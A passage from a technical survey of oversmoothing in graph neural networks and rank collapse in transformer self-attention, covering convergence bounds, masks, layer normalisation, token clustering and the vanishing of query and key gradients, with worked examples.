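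Multiplying X by the weight matrix W gives XW = e(cᵀW) + RW. The columns of RW are still perpendicular to e, and ‖RW‖ ≤ s‖R‖ by the definition of the spectral norm.

**ReLU.** Write one column as x = p − q, where p holds its positive entries, q holds the sizes of its negative entries, and both are zero elsewhere. ReLU keeps p and discards q. The squared distance of x from the line through e is ‖x‖² − (e·x)², and expanding it gives

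d(x)² − d(p)² = ‖q‖² − (e·q)² + 2(e·p)(e·q).

Since e has length 1, (e·q)² is at most ‖q‖². The last term is not negative either, because e, p and q have no negative entries. ReLU therefore cannot increase the distance.

One layer multiplies the distance by at most sλ, and k layers give

d(X(k)) ≤ (sλ)ᵏ d(X(0)).

The ReLU step fails if e has entries of both signs. For example, if e = (1, −1), ReLU turns e into (1, 0), which is not on the line spanned by e. This never happens for the GCN matrix, because all entries of e are positive.

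If sλ is below 1, the distance falls exponentially. As in the earlier two-node example, the informative range is 1 ≤ s < 1/λ, because weights with s below 1 shrink the features to zero anyway.

On the four-node graph used earlier (a triangle with one extra node attached), the GCN matrix has eigenvalues 1, about 0.56, 0 and about −0.15. So λ is about 0.564 and the threshold 1/λ is about 1.77. After ten layers, the bound on the distance is about 0.003 times the starting distance for s = 1, 0.19 times for s = 1.5 and 3.4 times for s = 2. The bound for s = 2 therefore does not rule out growth.

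Oono and Suzuki used the same graph to refute an earlier preprint's claim that the rank of a deep GCN's output falls to the number of connected components, which is one for this graph. With three non-negative features and identity weights, ReLU changes nothing, and the output can keep rank three at every depth. The features approach a rank-one matrix but never reach it, so "rank collapse" describes the limit as depth grows rather than the rank at any layer.

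They also applied the bound to random graphs with N nodes in which each possible edge exists with probability p. If Np, roughly the average degree, grows faster than log N, then for large N the condition sλ < 1 holds with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

s < (1/7) · √((Np − p + 1) / log(4N/ε)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases, so on large, dense graphs even weights with large norms satisfy the condition. The constants are very conservative. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 nodes, λ was between about 0.06 and 0.2, so the true thresholds were between 5 and 16, but the formula gives a value below 1 for graphs of that size with p at 0.1 or 0.5 and ε at 5 per cent.

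### A shorter proof through the energy

Cai and Wang (2020), in *A Note on Over-Smoothing for Graph Neural Networks*, reached the same condition more simply by following the degree-normalised Dirichlet energy, which adds up

‖Xᵢ/√(dᵢ+1) − Xⱼ/√(dⱼ+1)‖²

over the edges. Averaging multiplies this energy by at most λ² and the weights by at most s². For the activation function, it is enough to look at one edge at a time. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, and it makes no difference whether one divides by √(d+1) before or after applying it. No term can therefore grow, and after k layers the energy is at most (sλ)²ᵏ times its initial value.

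Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, has both properties, so the proof covers it too. Oono and Suzuki had expected that extension to be difficult. Tanh and the sigmoid don't commute with scaling, so the argument works for them only if all nodes have the same degree.

One lemma in the paper needs a correction because it takes the averaging factor from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian I − P, which overlooks large negative eigenvalues of P. For a graph of six nodes in two groups of three, with an edge between every pair of nodes from different groups, the GCN matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.25 and −0.5. The lemma gives an energy factor of 0.25² = 0.0625, but a feature that is 1 on one group and −1 on the other keeps (−0.5)² = 0.25 of its energy. Using the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of P other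 than 1, as in the definition of λ, repairs the proof.

Cai and Wang also called "over-smoothing" a misnomer, because their theorem concerns the energy itself, not the energy divided by the squared size of the features. Features that shrink to zero lose all their energy without becoming smoother relative to their size. Cai and Wang left the behaviour of the ratio as an open question. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* later gave a partial answer using the Hilbert distance, which ignores overall scale. It proves that, for certain activation functions, the features converge in direction to the dominant eigenvector of P if the initial features are positive and the weights are non-negative, although trained weights usually have both signs.

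### Where the features end up

The limit depends on how P is normalised. Let M = (D+I)⁻¹(A+I), the plain mean over a node and its neighbours. The GCN matrix is

(D+I)^(1/2) M (D+I)^(−1/2).

The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, and hence the same λ, but M preserves the constant vector and the GCN matrix preserves e. On the four-node graph, start with a feature that is 1 on the hanging node and 0 elsewhere. Repeated averaging with M brings it to about 0.167 on every node. With the GCN matrix it ends at about 0.236 on the node of degree 3, 0.204 on the two nodes of degree 2 and 0.167 on the hanging node. (Li and colleagues' theorem has the inverse square root of the degree in its formula, but their text correctly gives the square root.)

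A deep GCN in this regime can therefore still distinguish nodes of different degrees, but not nodes of the same degree in the same connected component. The features in each component converge to their own multiple of the degree pattern, so the only information left is a node's component and degree, which is of little use for most classification tasks.

### Attention, with a new matrix at every layer

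Wu and colleagues proved that graph attention does not prevent oversmoothing as long as the features stay bounded, even though a GAT can learn to give little weight to dissimilar neighbours.

If the features are bounded, the attention scores are too, so the softmax gives every edge a weight of at least some ε > 0 in every layer. Attention therefore cannot remove an edge. If the graph is connected and either has a self-loop at each node or is otherwise not bipartite, the product of enough consecutive attention matrices has only positive entries.

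Suppose all n² entries of such a product are at least c. Every output then gives each of the n items a weight of at least c, so all outputs have at least a fraction nc of their weights in common. The gap between the largest and smallest value of a feature shrinks to at most 1 − nc times its previous size. On a complete graph with scores between −2 and 2, every weight is at least e⁻⁴/n, so each layer shrinks the gap by at least 1.8 per cent. With scores between −5 and 5, the guaranteed reduction is less than 0.005 per cent per layer. Sharp enough attention can therefore make the guaranteed convergence extremely slow.

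The actual proof uses more general tools, including the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence of matrices from a given set can produce. Without activation functions, these tools give an exponential rate.

The theorem also assumes that if every weight is replaced by its absolute value and the resulting matrices are multiplied together, the entries of the product stay bounded at all depths. This condition is stronger than it looks. With 32 features and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/32, the absolute values in a column add up to about 4.5 on average, so these products grow exponentially with depth. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a common kind of random initialisation, even though the features themselves may not grow at all.

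The result also depends on the activation function. ReLU and its relatives multiply each number by a factor between 0 and 1, which can differ from node to node. Wu and colleagues show that if these factors fall below 1 by enough, often enough, the product of matrices goes to zero. Otherwise the factors approach 1 and averaging makes the nodes alike. To get an exponential rate for ReLU, they assume that within every block of some fixed number of layers, each feature is negative on at least one node before the activation. By their own lemma, this assumption makes the product go to zero, so the exponential theorem for ReLU describes collapse to zero. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the factors all stay below a fixed number less than 1 when the features are bounded, so under the paper's weight condition the features would shrink even without averaging.

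The paper also proves convergence for general activation functions, but without a rate and only for weights whose non-zero entries lie in symmetric positions. It justifies the symmetry requirement with a two-node counterexample in which both nodes have the same value before the activation and different values after it. No activation function that treats all nodes alike could produce this, so the example shows a limit of the proof method, and real networks may well converge without the symmetry.

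Wu and colleagues trained 128-layer GATs and 128-layer networks with P = D⁻¹A on six datasets, with several activation functions and ten runs each. The distance between items fell exponentially in both, but more slowly in the GATs. Since they measured only the absolute distance, their results do not rule out zero collapse. *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy* (2025) introduced a wider family of similarity measures that includes the Dirichlet energy, and found that attention-based graph networks oversmooth under those measures too.

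### When sλ exceeds 1

The bound (sλ)ᵏ gives no information once sλ is above 1. For this case, Oono and Suzuki constructed a two-node example in which the distance to the limit line grows, and another in which it shrinks from every starting point off the line.

On real citation networks, almost any weights put sλ above 1. The thresholds below come from their paper, and the last column follows from λ:

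| Graph | Threshold 1/λ | Layers needed to halve the bound at s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 1.0036 | about 190 |
| CiteSeer | 1.0013 | about 550 |
| PubMed | 1.0096 | about 73 |

These graphs are sparse, and differences between distant regions fade very slowly. Even with s = 1, the bound is far too weak to explain why a GCN on Cora gets worse after three layers. Most differences decay faster than the slowest one, so features may become too similar to classify much earlier, but the theorem does not prove this.

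To test the theory, Oono and Suzuki had to add about 2,500 random edges to Cora, which raised the threshold to 1.11. In almost every configuration, GCNs with s above the threshold were more accurate than those with s below it. When they trained a three-layer network, s did not fall below the threshold. Both findings agree with the theorem, but they also suggest that it does not apply to successful networks.

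Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021) made this a central objection in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, pointing out that common random initialisations already give norms above 1 (close to 2 for large square Gaussian matrices) and that training usually increases them. On Cora, the distance to the limit subspace fell with depth in untrained GCNs and rose in trained ones. Without two standard regularisation methods, GCNs of every depth they tried reached high training accuracy, which would be impossible if the nodes had become indistinguishable. The deeper GCNs needed more training steps and did worse on unseen nodes.

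The fall in untrained networks shows that s overstates how much the weights stretch a typical vector, since a Gaussian matrix with norm 2 leaves such a vector's length about the same. ReLU then removes part of that length even without averaging, an effect that later became the subject of a dispute. The rise does not occur in all trained networks, since Wu and colleagues' 128-layer networks still oversmoothed after training. Large weights can keep nodes apart, and some researchers have since initialised networks with them, but ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

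### Non-symmetric averaging

The three-step proof relies on perpendicular eigenvectors, which a non-symmetric P generally lacks. In one example, two hubs share an edge, each hub has ten further neighbours with no other connections, and every node averages over itself and its neighbours. If one hub starts at 1, the other at −1 and all other nodes at 0, one step moves both hubs to 0, ten nodes to 0.5 and ten to −0.5. The sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 2 to 5. Repeated averaging still makes the node values converge, but a proof that needs the ordinary distance to shrink in every layer fails.

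This is not a problem without activation functions, because one can study Pᵏ as a whole. Keriven wrote in 2025 that no proof was known for networks with activation functions and non-symmetric row-stochastic matrices in general. That is slightly too strong, because Wu and colleagues' theorem covers such matrices under the extra conditions on weights and features, but no bound as simple as (sλ)ᵏ was known. Keriven also reported several datasets on which a single averaging step can increase the ordinary distance, yet the features of nonlinear networks still appeared to converge exponentially.

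Ed-dib and Aboussalah have since closed part of the gap by changing how they measure distance. They weight each node by its entry in the stationary distribution π, which gives the hubs more influence:

R(X) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖².

In the example with two hubs, this quantity falls from 0.375 to about 0.156 in the same step. The theorem covers lazy random walks on connected undirected graphs, where each node keeps part of its own value. These walks are reversible (πᵢPᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ), so P behaves like a symmetric matrix under the new weighting. Averaging therefore multiplies the square root of R by at most λ. An activation function that never increases the difference between two numbers cannot increase any term of the sum. The theorem assumes s ≤ 1, but the same steps give a factor of sλ per layer for larger s.

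The weighting also works for a fixed P that is not reversible, if the graph is strongly connected and every node keeps some of its own value. The square of a weighted mean is at most the weighted mean of the squares, and the two are equal only when all the averaged values agree. Each step therefore still strictly reduces R unless R is already zero. The reduction factor can be closer to 1 than λ² is, in which case the argument allows only smaller weights.

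This argument does not apply to attention, because each layer has its own P and therefore its own π. A weighting that guarantees shrinkage in one layer may allow growth in the next. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier attempt to prove oversmoothing for GATs had mistakenly assumed the same stationary distribution in every layer.

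## Rank collapse in self-attention, from 2021

An attention layer computes its averaging matrix from its input, so tokens that have become more alike get more similar rows of attention weights, and the next layer makes them even more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this feedback can drive the output of a stack of attention layers toward rank one much faster than a fixed averaging matrix would. Their theorem covers attention without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or feed-forward layers, which transform each token separately.

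### The bound and its conditions

The proof follows the residual, which is what remains of X after subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows. Dong and colleagues measure its size r by multiplying the largest absolute column sum by the largest absolute row sum and taking the square root. For L layers with one attention head each, they proved

r(L) ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r(0)^(3^L), where c = 4β/√d_qk.

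Here d_qk is the width of the queries and keys. In every layer, the largest absolute column sum of W_Q W_Kᵀ, multiplied by the size of W_V (measured in the same way as the residual), is at most the constant β. With H heads per layer, c becomes 4βH/√d_qk.

Multiplying both sides by √c gives a simpler form:

√c · r(L) ≤ (√c · r(0))^(3^L).

The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so this kind of convergence is called "doubly exponential". But the bound shrinks only if √c · r(0) is below 1. If it is above 1, the bound grows just as fast and gives no information. For one head, the paper's stated conditions are c < 1 and a small initial residual. For several heads, its only stated condition is c < 1, which is not enough on its own.

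Ordinary inputs are far outside the guaranteed range. If 128 tokens have 768 independent standard normal features each, r(0) is above 250, so c would have to be below about 0.00002. Dong and colleagues called the estimate pessimistic because their networks also collapsed well outside that range.

Later summaries can omit these conditions. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026) gives the result as (4β)^(3^L) · r(0), where β depends on spectral norms. That formula would imply collapse from any starting point whenever 4β is below 1, but the original theorem does not imply this.

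### Why the rate is cubic

Write token i as x + δᵢ, where x is a vector common to all tokens and δᵢ is the token's own deviation from it. With M = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_qk, the score of token j for token i is

x M xᵀ + δᵢ M xᵀ + x M δⱼᵀ + δᵢ M δⱼᵀ.

The first two terms are the same for every j, so they add a constant to each row of scores, which softmax cancels. The term x M δⱼᵀ varies with j but not with i, so it changes every row of P in the same way. Only δᵢ M δⱼᵀ can make the rows differ, and it is a product of two deviations. If the deviations have size r, the rows of P differ by order r².

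The layer then multiplies P by the values. Each row of P sums to 1, so the common vector x contributes equally to every output. The outputs can differ only through the differences between rows of P, of order r², multiplied by the deviations δⱼ, of order r, so the differences between outputs are of order r³.

The effect can be calculated exactly for two tokens with one feature each. Let their values be δ and −δ, and set all weights to 1. Each token has score δ² for itself and −δ² for the other, so one attention layer turns δ into δ · tanh(δ²), which is close to δ³ when δ is small. The table compares this result with exact cubing and with halving.

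| Layers | Two-token attention | r → r³ | Halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0625 |

Halving at each layer would take 26 layers to match three layers of cubing. The theorem does not cover this example because its constants guarantee collapse only when δ is below about 0.35.

The two tokens merge much more slowly when they start further apart. If δ starts at 2, the first layer reduces it by less than 0.1 per cent, because each token gives almost all its attention to itself, and δ takes about 110 layers to fall below 1. If δ starts at 3, this takes nearly a million layers. The tokens always merge eventually, but the cubic rate applies only once they are close. The general proof has a similar restriction because it replaces eˣ with the upper bound 1 + 2x, which holds only for x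 between 0 and about 1.26.

Lapenna and Fioresi (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, found that making the columns of P sum to 1 as well as the rows preserves rank better than softmax does, but that rank still decays doubly exponentially. This happens for much the same reason as with softmax. The extra normalisation also cancels terms common to a column, so nearly identical tokens get nearly uniform weights.

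### Paths, skip connections and feed-forward layers

Dong and colleagues rewrote a network with several heads as a sum over paths. A path goes through one head in each layer, so L layers with H heads each give Hᴸ paths. Each path contributes a term P_path X W_path, where P_path is the product of the attention matrices along the path and W_path is the product of the weights. P_path is row-stochastic because it is a product of row-stochastic matrices. When every path's term converges to a matrix with identical rows, the sum does too, regardless of the number of heads.

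A skip connection lets a path bypass a layer. With six layers and two heads per layer, there are 729 paths. Of these, 64 go through six heads, 12 go through a single head, and one bypasses all attention and delivers the input unchanged. Collapse is therefore no longer inevitable. Dong and colleagues proved only a weak result here, though. They showed that infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual at least as large as at the start, but their example sets the value weights to zero, so the attention layers do nothing. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

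They also suspected that transformers rely mainly on short paths. To test this, they trained three six-layer models and measured the accuracy of randomly sampled paths of each length. The models had to memorise random labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, sort eight letters, or find which of ten points lie on the convex hull. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 80, 60 and 65 per cent respectively, while long paths were little better than guessing. The models evidently relied on short paths, but this doesn't show that cubic collapse made the long ones inaccurate. The cubic argument applies only when the tokens entering each layer are nearly identical. With skip connections, the attention matrices along a long path are computed from features that need not have collapsed.

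A feed-forward layer multiplies c by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase distances. This weakens the upper bound but does not prove that collapse slows down. The layer can enlarge a small difference between tokens, but it gives identical tokens identical outputs.

The main experiment tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. Without skip connections, the residual fell rapidly relative to the size of the features in all three models, so shrinking features cannot explain the result. Feed-forward layers did not seem to help, but Dong and colleagues warned that removing skip connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward layers inputs unlike any in training.

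In a smaller experiment that avoided that problem, a single attention layer learned to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one step at a time, until its error was almost zero. The layer was then applied repeatedly to its own output. The two points converged with 32 hidden dimensions, but the convergence was hardly visible with 128. Adding a feed-forward layer or a skip connection stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.

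### Masks

The cubic argument requires every token to attend to every other one. Under a causal mask, the rows of P differ even if all the scores are equal, because later tokens average over more tokens. With two tokens and equal scores, the rows are (1, 0) and (½, ½), so each layer halves the gap between the tokens, as in the last column of the table.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that collapse is still exponential for a large class of masks. It is enough that information from some token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under a causal mask, the first token has this property. Their bound on the distance between X and the nearest matrix with identical rows, after k layers, is

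C · (1 − εʳ)^(k/r).

In this formula, ε is the smallest attention weight on any permitted connection, and r is the fewest layers in which information from one such token can reach every token. The theorem assumes that the query and key weights are bounded and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as depth grows. Common Gaussian initialisations satisfy this weight condition, though they violated the corresponding one in the group's earlier theorem on graph attention.

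Masks that allow only local attention have a larger r, which weakens the bound. They can also slow the collapse itself, as an example with 128 tokens and equal weights shows. Under a full causal mask, each token averages over itself and all earlier tokens; under a local causal mask, it averages over itself and its immediate predecessor. Both matrices have the same eventual smoothing rate, λ = ½, but a random walker starting at the last token needs about 6 steps on average to reach the first token under the full mask and 254 under the local one. As a result, most of the collapse comes hundreds of layers later with the local mask.

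Wu and colleagues tested four masks on attention-only versions of BERT, using 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. The token representations collapsed under all four masks, but more slowly under the more local ones. Sharper attention also slowed the initial collapse, especially without a local mask. But local attention needs more layers to carry information between distant tokens.

### Collapse that grows with context length

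Dong and colleagues' theorem concerns collapse with depth. The near-collapse described earlier, which Nait Saada and colleagues found by analyzing eigenvalues, needs only one layer and a long text. They also computed the singular values of the same random softmax matrix over T tokens. As T grows, the largest tends to 1, and the second-largest is about 2σ/√T, where σ depends only on the scale of the query and key weights. They call this rank collapse in width, where "width" means context length.

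They measure it by the stable rank of XXᵀ, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. It tends to 1 as T grows. (The theorem puts the excess over 1 at order T⁻³, which seems too small: about T eigenvalues of relative size 1/T contribute T · 1/T² = 1/T.)

In deep networks, they found that the gradients for the value weights explode. The squared norm of the derivative of the output with respect to a layer's value weights grows at least as fast as T^(L−1). This depends on their choice of scale. They gave the value weights variance 1, to compensate for the shrinking in every direction but one. The more usual variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features, divides the squared derivative by d^(L−1). Since T is at most d in their analysis, the lower bound then no longer grows with T. Their model draws the attention matrices independently of the features,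 so this rescaling leaves the tokens exactly as similar as before. Similar tokens can therefore go with gradients of very different sizes. (For the query and key weights, collapsed tokens can make gradients vanish for a separate reason.)

One proposed remedy is to subtract 1/T from every entry of the attention matrix, where T is the number of tokens. Each row then sums to 0, so the layer no longer passes on the mean of all tokens. In the model used to analyze it, the stable rank grows in proportion to T, and the expected squared gradient no longer grows exponentially with depth. But if the initial query and key weights are so small that all attention weights are about 1/T, the subtraction leaves a matrix close to zero.

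Nait Saada and colleagues also measured untrained BERT-type models. The stable rank approached 1 as the context grew, even with layer normalisation, skip connections or both. Subtracting the uniform part of the attention matrix prevented this, but only slowed the collapse with depth. That collapse continued even when they replaced the attention matrix with the identity, so that no token received anything from another. The random value matrices cause this remaining collapse, because their product pushes every token's features towards one line. Tokens on a line form a rank-one matrix but can have different lengths and opposite signs, so a stable rank near 1 does not prove oversmoothing.

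### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales each token's features to a standard size. Dong and colleagues argued that it "plays no role" in rank collapse, because they could absorb the rescaling into the weight matrix to the right of X. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the weight matrix cannot absorb the rescaling, because normalisation gives each token its own factor and so multiplies X by a diagonal matrix from the left.

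With layer normalisation simplified to scaling every token to length 1, the tokens still converge exponentially to a common point if the value matrices are orthogonal, every token can reach every other through the mask, and the initial tokens are linearly independent. With other value matrices, the tokens need not converge to a common point.

The counterexample has two tokens with two features each, a causal mask and equal attention scores. The value matrix has rows (1, w) and (0, 1), with w above 1. If the first token is already at (0, 1), it stays there. If the second token is at (a, b), attention and the value matrix produce half of (a, b + wa + 1). The 1 comes from the first token, and it cancels with wa when a = −1/w. For w = 2, the second token can therefore stay at about (−0.5, −0.87), 150 degrees away from the first. It converges to this point from 150 of the 360 degrees of possible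 starting directions. Without normalisation, the second token would be half as long after one layer, so the terms would no longer cancel and the token would move towards the first.

Wu and colleagues extended this to longer sequences. They showed that, for some choice of weights, there are at least 2ᵏ resting configurations of rank k for every k up to the number of tokens or the number of features, whichever is smaller. There is a positive probability that an input does not converge to rank one. They proved convergence by treating each token as if all earlier ones had already settled, and the regions of attraction were fairly small in simulations.

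*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that layer normalisation leaves the rank of the features unchanged under its assumptions, and concludes that normalisation does not prevent collapse. This conclusion does not follow, because keeping the rank unchanged in each layer does not determine the limit. Without normalisation, the features in the two-token example have rank two at every finite depth but approach rank one in the limit. In Wu and colleagues' example, normalisation changes the limit.

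In their experiments with randomly initialised BERT models, adding layer normalisation alone kept the distance between tokens well above zero. This is compatible with the stable ranks near 1 that Nait Saada and colleagues measured, because the stable rank of XXᵀ uses fourth powers of the singular values of X. A second singular value one third as large as the first adds only about 0.012 to the stable rank.

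### Tokens as particles that form clusters

In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) model tokens as interacting particles and depth as time. At each moment, a token moves a little in the direction of its attention output, as in a network with skip connections. They proved that when the weights are the same at all depths, tokens gather around limiting objects. The initial tokens determine where these objects lie, and the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine their type. When each token has only one feature, the attention matrix converges to a low-rank matrix of zeros and ones, so each token ends up attending to a single "leader".

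The earlier pair of tokens at δ and −δ shows how several leaders can remain. With a skip connection, each layer turns δ into δ · (1 + tanh(δ²)). The two values now move apart, and each token's attention to itself approaches 1.

Most later work also normalises the tokens, so that they move on a sphere. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved that under a causal mask, with the identity as value matrix, all tokens eventually merge into one cluster. In their simulations this seldom happened, and the tokens instead formed several clusters that lasted for a very long time. The tokens at 3 and −3 in the network without skip connections are also slow to merge, and take nearly a million layers to come close. A theorem about infinite depth may therefore not be a good guide to how a network with a hundred layers behaves.

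Several clusters can also be permanent. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) found resting states with many clusters in normalised attention with very many tokens and features. These states exist when tokens are more similar to members of their own cluster than to any others, by a margin that does not vanish as the dimension grows. Attention between clusters then falls exponentially with the dimension.

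When the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues, the first token in causal attention converges to ξ, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or to −ξ, because it attends only to itself. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that, for such matrices, every later token also converges to one of these two points for almost every starting position.

In November 2026, Nguyen, Do and colleagues proved part of this in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. The abstract presents the result as holding whenever the largest eigenvalue is positive, but the theorem also requires a symmetric value matrix with fixed eigenvectors and a query-key matrix with a particular block structure. If all earlier tokens converge to ξ or −ξ, then the next token keeps returning arbitrarily close to one of these points, except on one trajectory. This is weaker than the convergence assumed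 for the earlier tokens, so the theorem alone cannot be applied to each token in turn. In a simulation with 64 tokens, two features and 5,000 layers with shared random weights, the tokens did gather in two opposite clusters.

Later that month, *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved the general conjecture. In its simplest counterexample, the value matrix multiplies a token's first feature by 8 and its second by 3, so ξ is (1, 0). The second token's score for the first is always 0, and its score for itself is about 1.93 times the square of its second feature. With the first token at (1, 0), the second can settle at (−0.8, 0.6), where it gives one third of its attention to the first token and two thirds to itself. If it moves closer to −ξ, its second feature shrinks, which lowers its attention to itself, and the first token pulls it back. If it moves away from −ξ, its attention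 to itself rises, and the value matrix pushes it back towards −ξ. About 38 per cent of 20,000 random starts ended at a resting point like this.

Yi also found the exact condition for two tokens with two features when the query-key matrix is diagonal with entries a ≥ 0 and b. Some value matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues holds the second token stably away from both ξ and −ξ if and only if b − a > (1 + a)/2. Nguyen and colleagues' block condition keeps b − a below ½, so the two papers do not contradict each other. With another query-key matrix, Yi constructed a stable arrangement of three tokens in three directions at least 90 degrees apart. These models have one head, the same weights in every layer and no feed-forward layers, so they do not predict how many clusters a real language model forms.

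Yi proved that when the largest eigenvalue is repeated, every resting configuration except a single common cluster is unstable, because a token held away from the others can escape along the additional direction. Convergence to one cluster from almost every starting configuration has been proved only in some cases, such as when the largest eigenvalue occurs at least as many times as there are tokens. Karagodin and colleagues proved that all tokens merge for the identity matrix, the extreme case in which all eigenvalues are equal.

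## Collapsed tokens and the gradients of queries and keys, from 2022

Dong and colleagues showed that attention can make tokens collapse, but not how the collapse affects training. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues proved that when all tokens entering an attention layer are equal, the layer's query and key weights receive no gradient, though its value weights still can. They also calculated how quickly tokens align in a transformer with random weights and skip connections.

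### Why the gradient vanishes

An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors. If all the value vectors are equal, every weighted average is the same, so changing the attention weights does not change the output. Queries and keys affect the output only through these weights, so their gradients are zero. This holds for any softmax attention matrix, whether or not the network has been trained.

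A derivative shows how the gradient behaves when the tokens are nearly equal. Let vⱼ be the value vector of token j and oᵢ the output for token i. Raising the score of j for i by a small amount ε moves the output by

ε · Pᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ),

which is small when the value vectors are close together. The score itself depends on the query weights through token j's key, and the softmax again cancels any part that all keys share. The query gradient therefore contains two small factors, a difference between values and a difference between keys. If the tokens differ by an amount r, the gradient is of order r².

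Calculating its exact size requires averaging over random weights, which the softmax makes difficult. Noci and colleagues therefore assumed uniform attention, with every entry of P equal to 1/n. They justified this by proving that the scores go to zero as the queries and keys grow infinitely wide while the token vectors' width stays fixed. Real queries and keys are usually no wider than the tokens, so this limit is fairly far from practice.

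With equal widths d and the usual weight variance of 1/d, a score has variance ‖xᵢ‖²‖xⱼ‖²/d². For tokens of length 1, the variance is only 1/d², so attention is almost uniform. For tokens of length √d, the usual length after layer normalisation, the variance is 1, so typical attention weights in a row differ by a factor of two or three. This agrees with the paper's simulations, in which the formulas fit very well for small inputs and less well for larger ones.

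Under uniform attention, with x̄ as the mean token and S as the layer's output, the expected squared derivatives are

E‖∂S/∂W_V‖² = d n ‖x̄‖²,

E‖∂S/∂W_Q‖² = (1/(d n²)) · ‖X‖² · ‖XᵀX − n x̄x̄ᵀ‖².

The formula for the keys has the same form. The matrix XᵀX − n x̄x̄ᵀ is n times the covariance of the tokens around their mean, so it is zero when all the tokens are equal. The value derivative depends only on the mean token, which remains when the tokens collapse. For tokens of a given length, the mean is longest when they are all equal.

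A rank-one X can still have nonzero covariance, since tokens on one line can differ. At one point the paper states that any rank-one X makes the covariance zero, but its theorem correctly requires equal tokens.

The theorem also does not guarantee a nonzero loss gradient for the value weights W_V. These formulas give the derivatives of the layer's output, and the loss gradient can still be zero if the errors of different tokens cancel.

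### Two tokens

For two tokens, the covariance term is

XᵀX − 2x̄x̄ᵀ = ½ (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ.

Its norm is half the squared gap between the tokens. If the tokens keep their length, the query derivative is therefore proportional to the squared gap, so halving the gap divides the derivative by four.

Suppose both tokens have length √d and the cosine of the angle between them is c. The squared gap is then 2d(1 − c), and the formulas give a typical (root-mean-square) derivative of d(1 − c)/√2 for the queries and d√(1 + c) for the values. In units of d:

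| Cosine | Query derivative | Value derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 1.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.0071 | 1.41 |

At a cosine of 0.99, the value derivative is about 200 times as large as the query derivative in the same layer and for the same input.

### How fast tokens align despite skip connections

Noci and colleagues then followed the tokens through a transformer with skip connections. Each block adds α₁ times the attention output to the tokens and then adds α₂ times the feed-forward layer's output. They left out normalisation and used linear activations.

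Two quantities are enough to find the average correlation ρ between tokens. One is N = ‖X‖², the sum of the squared token lengths. The other is C, the sum of the inner products over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, which equals n²‖x̄‖². If all tokens have the same expected length, then

ρ = (C/N − 1)/(n − 1).

Random weights with mean zero make the branch uncorrelated with the skip path, so their contributions to C and N add up. Uniform attention gives every token the same output, with a total squared length of C/n. On average, the attention step therefore changes the two quantities as follows:

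C → (1 + α₁²) C, N → N + α₁² C/n.

The feed-forward step multiplies both by 1 + α₂², which leaves ρ unchanged. In this linear model, only attention aligns the tokens.

The paper gives general formulas, from which one can calculate a simple case. Start with n tokens of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that C = N = n, and set α₁ = 1. After L blocks,

ρ = (2ᴸ − 1)/(2ᴸ + n − 1).

For 64 tokens, the correlation is 0.50 after 6 blocks and 0.98 after 12. Doubling the number of tokens delays the alignment by only about one block. Skip connections prevent exact collapse at any finite depth, as Dong and colleagues argued, but a stack of ordinary depth can come very close to it.

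The remedy that Noci and colleagues proposed is to multiply each branch by 1/√L. In the same example, C then grows by a factor of (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which tends to e ≈ 2.72, and the correlation tends to

ρ = (e − 1)/(e − 1 + n),

or about 0.03 for 64 tokens, however deep the network is. The scaling also controls the lengths of the tokens. Without it, the average squared length in this example grows about 266,000-fold in 12 blocks. If both branches have the factor 1/√L, it grows less than threefold.

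These figures are for linear activations. The proof does not cover ReLU, but measurements on transformers with random weights showed the same pattern. Normalising each branch's input slowed the alignment when the branches were unscaled, but with 1/√L scaling, the placement of normalisation made little difference.

### Unequal gradients and the need for Adam

Transformers usually train poorly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual alternative, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients still change. Noci and colleagues suggested that the imbalance between queries and values may be one reason transformers need Adam.

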